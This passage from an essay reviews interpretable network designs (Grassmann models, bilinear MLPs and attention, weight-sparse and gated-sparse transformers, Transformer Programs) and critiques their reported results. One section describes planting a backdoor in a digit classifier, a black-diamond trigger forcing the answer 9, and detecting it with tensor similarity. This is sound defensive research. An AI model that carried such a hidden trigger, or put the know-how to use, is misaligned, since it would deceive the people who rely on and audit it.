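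Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training can produce very succinct transformers and describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't store large counters, since these might take much less computation to verify. If trained language models belonged to such a class, the exponential lower bounds would no longer apply to them.

The evidence from trained networks points to more ordinary obstacles. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' models learned the same simple method, and the shortest proofs were weak because small errors accumulated. In ARC's recurrent network, the obstacle was a set of densely connected neurons. Language models present another obstacle because they have learned a great many facts that don't follow from each other. A description that predicts a language model's answers has to include those facts, so it must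 be long, whichever operation the network uses to mix positions.

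## Whether networks built to be traceable are easier to explain

Ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions, not for being easy to describe. Several groups have therefore changed the network by removing attention, simplifying it or limiting what it can do. If attention is the main obstacle, these changes should produce better explanations. The changed network must also remain accurate enough to be worth explaining.

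### How well the Grassmann model predicts

Zhang compared his Grassmann model, which mixes tokens through the planes that pairs of them span, with transformers of about the same size. He trained both on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

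| Layers | Tokens per text | Transformer | Grassmann model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 248.4 | 275.7 | 11.0% |
| 6, with other distances between paired tokens | 128 | 253.6 | 282.3 | 11.3% |
| 12 | 256 | 235.2 | 261.1 | 11.0% |

Zhang writes that the gap is 10–15% and suggests that it narrows with depth, but his tables show a steady 11%. The larger figures come from pairing the results differently. For example, he compares 282.3 with 248.4, which gives 13.6%. The 12-layer models also processed longer texts, so a narrower gap wouldn't have shown that depth was the cause.

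A more serious inconsistency concerns which tokens the model can use. The paper describes its pairing as causal, but also says that each token forms pairs only with later tokens, starting with the next one. The next token is the one the model has to predict, so a model with access to it should learn to copy it and reach a perplexity not far above 1. Since the reported values are above 260, the code probably paired each token with earlier ones instead.

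The other experiment used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A Grassmann classifier got 85.4% right and a transformer classifier 85.1%, a difference of about 27 out of roughly 10,000 test pairs. Both classifiers received their vectors from DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, so attention had already combined information from different words. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a model works without attention.

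alphaXiv's replication, *Attention Is Not All You Need*, was less favourable to the Grassmann model on Wikitext-2 and more favourable on SNLI. Its best transformer reached a perplexity of 168.7 and its best Grassmann model 244.6. Compared with Zhang's best runs, the transformer improved by 28% and the Grassmann model by only 6%, so Zhang's transformers may have been poorly trained. The resulting gap of 45% isn't an exact comparison either, because the best transformer read texts of 256 tokens and the best Grassmann model texts of 128.

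alphaXiv trained both classifiers from scratch on SNLI. The Grassmann classifier scored 71.3% and the transformer 66.7%. This is better evidence than Zhang's that the Grassmann layer can replace attention on some tasks, though both scores are far below those the classifiers achieved with DistilBERT.

### Whether planes are a smaller description

Zhang expects planes to be easier to summarise than attention tables because they have fewer degrees of freedom. In his six-layer models, however, describing a layer's planes takes more numbers than the matching transformer layer has attention weights, unless the text is longer than about 170 tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, the layer's six distances give 6 × 128 − 43 = 725 pairs, since 43 pairs would run past the end. The reduced vectors have 32 numbers, so each pair's plane has 496 Plücker coordinates, but 60 numbers are enough to specify it. The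 layer therefore produces 725 × 60 = 43,500 numbers, while the transformer layer's four heads produce 33,024 attention weights.

Both totals overstate how much varies. The attention weights depend only on the 32,768 numbers in the 128 token vectors, and the planes depend only on the 4,096 numbers in the 128 reduced vectors. This is a real advantage for the Grassmann layer, but it comes from shrinking the vectors to 32 numbers, not from using planes. Four attention heads with four numbers in each query and each key would also compute their weights from 4,096 numbers.

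Neither Zhang nor alphaXiv tested whether the Grassmann model is easier to explain. Its design is known to reduce accuracy and only might improve interpretability, so designs whose explanations have been tested are better evidence.

### MLP layers that multiply

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the MLP layers and left attention alone. Each neuron in a bilinear layer takes two readings of its input and multiplies them, without a ReLU. The layer's output in any chosen direction is then a sum of products of two input numbers, and one symmetric matrix Q contains all the coefficients. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i gives

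output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)².

The formula is exact, and Q comes from the weights alone.

Suppose a feature should be active when a sentence contains both a negation and a bad word, as in "not sad". Let n and b be 1 if the negation and the bad word are present and 0 otherwise, so the activation is n × b. The eigenvectors point along n + b and n − b, and the formula becomes

nb = (n + b)²/4 − (n − b)²/4.

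With only a negation, the two terms are both 1/4 and cancel. With both words, the terms are 1 and 0, so the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One feature makes positive words more likely after a negation if the model would otherwise predict negative ones. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but they also tested features in three language models with up to 16 layers. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the activation with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

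The evidence from image models is stronger. In a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by 0.01%. Without running the classifier on any images, Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misread digits. They had therefore used the weights alone to predict how the network would fail.

This method meets the standard of analytic traceability for one direction of one layer's output whenever a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Leaving out the others changes the output by at most the largest omitted eigenvalue times the squared length of the input. Explaining a whole language model is harder because researchers have to know which output directions matter. For deep models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a sample of text. An eigenvector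 may also combine several meanings.

In language models, bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers and nearly as well as the gated layers that are common today. In Pearce and colleagues' comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss after equal training time and a slightly worse loss after equal amounts of data.

### Attention without softmax

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to attention. A bilinear attention head computes two tables of scores and multiplies them entry by entry, with no softmax. If the two scores between "sat" and "cat" are 2 and 3, the weight is 6, whatever other words the sentence contains. A higher score for one token no longer reduces the weights on the others, so a single entry in the head's tables is easier to interpret.

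The weights themselves become harder to interpret because they can be negative and needn't add up to one. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that attention in a related design can no longer be thought of as selecting or averaging values.

A bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5, because its two scores each multiply two token vectors and the value contributes a fifth vector. Stacking two layers gives degree 25, and stacking 12 gives a degree of about 244 million. Nobody could write out such a polynomial, but some of its properties can be calculated layer by layer.

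Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this to define tensor similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that compares two models using only their weights. It equals 1 exactly when both models compute the same function, apart from a positive factor. For example, one layer could compute nb with a single neuron, and another could compute (n + b)²/4 − (n − b)²/4 with two. Their weights differ, but their tensor similarity is 1 because the second expression simplifies to nb.

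To test the measure, the researchers planted a backdoor in an attention-free bilinear network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. They trained it to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%. The researchers then compared versions of the network saved before and after they introduced the backdoor. The table shows how clearly each method separated the two groups.

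| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Comparing the weights directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change and linked it to the digit 9 without using any images. But it needs a clean version of the network for comparison and doesn't reveal the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown more thoroughly how to detect changes than how to find the components responsible.

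Tensor similarity showed sharp transitions during the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, where other measures showed mostly gradual change. It gives a short summary of how two models differ across all inputs, but it doesn't describe what either model does.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, compared bilinear attention with softmax attention in models with about 500 million parameters. The bilinear model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss, and it had about 10% more parameters. Bilinear attention did much worse in smaller models. Riggs estimates that its true performance lies between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The models also normalised their queries and keys, a step that the exact algebra doesn't cover.

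Removing the softmax doesn't make a deep model easy to expand either. Riggs accepts that analysing such a model term by term would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. Path expansion in ordinary transformers has the same problem. Few researchers have tried other methods. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

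### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept softmax attention but removed connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. They counted the nonzero weights in each circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing just the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task,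 which shows that the model depends on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

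The head uses one channel to determine where it attends and another to carry the information. Luger and colleagues doubted that rank-1 units could reproduce ordinary heads, but on this task the head behaves like a rank-1 unit. An attention head can therefore be about as simple to explain as a transcoder feature if training leaves it very few connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head then detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each opening bracket has a signal of 1, two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it mistake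 a flat list for a nested one. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, so the finding applied beyond the sparse model.

Few explanations of attention heads have predicted new errors in this way. However, Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, uses two heads and was only partly interpretable. Some neurons and channels were still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives broader evidence, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

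Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model together with translations between its internal vectors and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

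Because Gao and colleagues removed weights from every part of the model, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from simpler attention.

### Switching off most attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, restricted only the attention in already trained models. They gave each head a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key, and a closed gate makes the attention weight exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to a chosen target.

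| Model | Tokens per text | Gates still open | Original loss | Target loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 | about 2% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 | about 4% |

In a typical GPT-2 head, most tokens now attend to nothing at all, which softmax alone doesn't allow.

Draye and colleagues measured interpretability by counting how many heads, and how many connections between tokens, they needed to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models required 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For copying a string of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 required 9 heads instead of 61. The reduction in heads is the better evidence, because training had removed nearly all the connections and circuits were therefore bound to contain fewer of them.

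Sparse attention also reduced a problem that Kamath and colleagues had found in their attribution graphs, that many heads may carry a single link between features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original GPT-2. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to explain 90% of a link, and the time to compute a graph fell from hours to minutes.

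These results weaken the argument from the number of attention weights, since a model can lose more than 99% of them and predict text almost as well. But the remaining weights differ from text to text, so they don't provide a fixed summary. They also depend on tokens whose gates are closed, because the head computes the softmax over all tokens before it applies the gates. In "the cat sat", replacing "the" with "black" would still lower the weight on "cat", even if a closed gate removed "black" from the attention map.

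The further training may also have changed how the model works, so an explanation of the sparse version might not apply to the original. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs this extra training. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### Transformers that convert to code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts transformers so that each trained network can be converted exactly into a Python program. The residual stream stores named variables, each in its own place and with a small number of possible values, instead of overlapping features.

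1. It reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
2. A learned table gives the key value that each query value should look for.
3. The head attends entirely to the nearest match, or to the first token if there is none, and writes what it copies there as a new variable.

If each variable has ten possible values, three variable names and a table of ten entries describe the head completely.

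On a toy task, the model read sequences such as "a1b2b2a" and had to give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier in the sequence, here 1. It learned to do this perfectly. The code shows a previous-token head feeding an induction head, the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had to reconstruct from the weights of ordinary models.

The program gives the same answer as the network on every input, so its error is zero. Where each head attends still depends on the text, so content-dependent mixing doesn't by itself rule out a short, exact description. This network has one because each head attends to only one token and the variables never overlap.

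These restrictions make good solutions hard to learn. The programs scored above 99% on five of seven tasks, such as sorting or reversing strings of at most 8 or 16 symbols. The lowest score was 75.7%, for listing symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap grew to over 50 percentage points with longer strings and a larger set of symbols. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because they could write perfect programs of this kind for many of the tasks, but training failed to find them.

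The programs did better on a practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They scored 76.1 on the 100-point F1 scale, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. The ordinary transformer was also small, and both models read only sentences of up to 32 words.

Exact code can still be hard to understand. One program for sorting strings of up to eight symbols is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that turn its variables into an answer. Much of it consists of rules of thumb: one head, for example, looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. A person can write a sorting program with two layers and one head, while the best learned program used three layers of eight heads. Friedman and colleagues themselves question whether larger programs would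 be easier to understand than an ordinary network. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this work with the Discrete Transformer, a design also meant to produce programs people can read and check.
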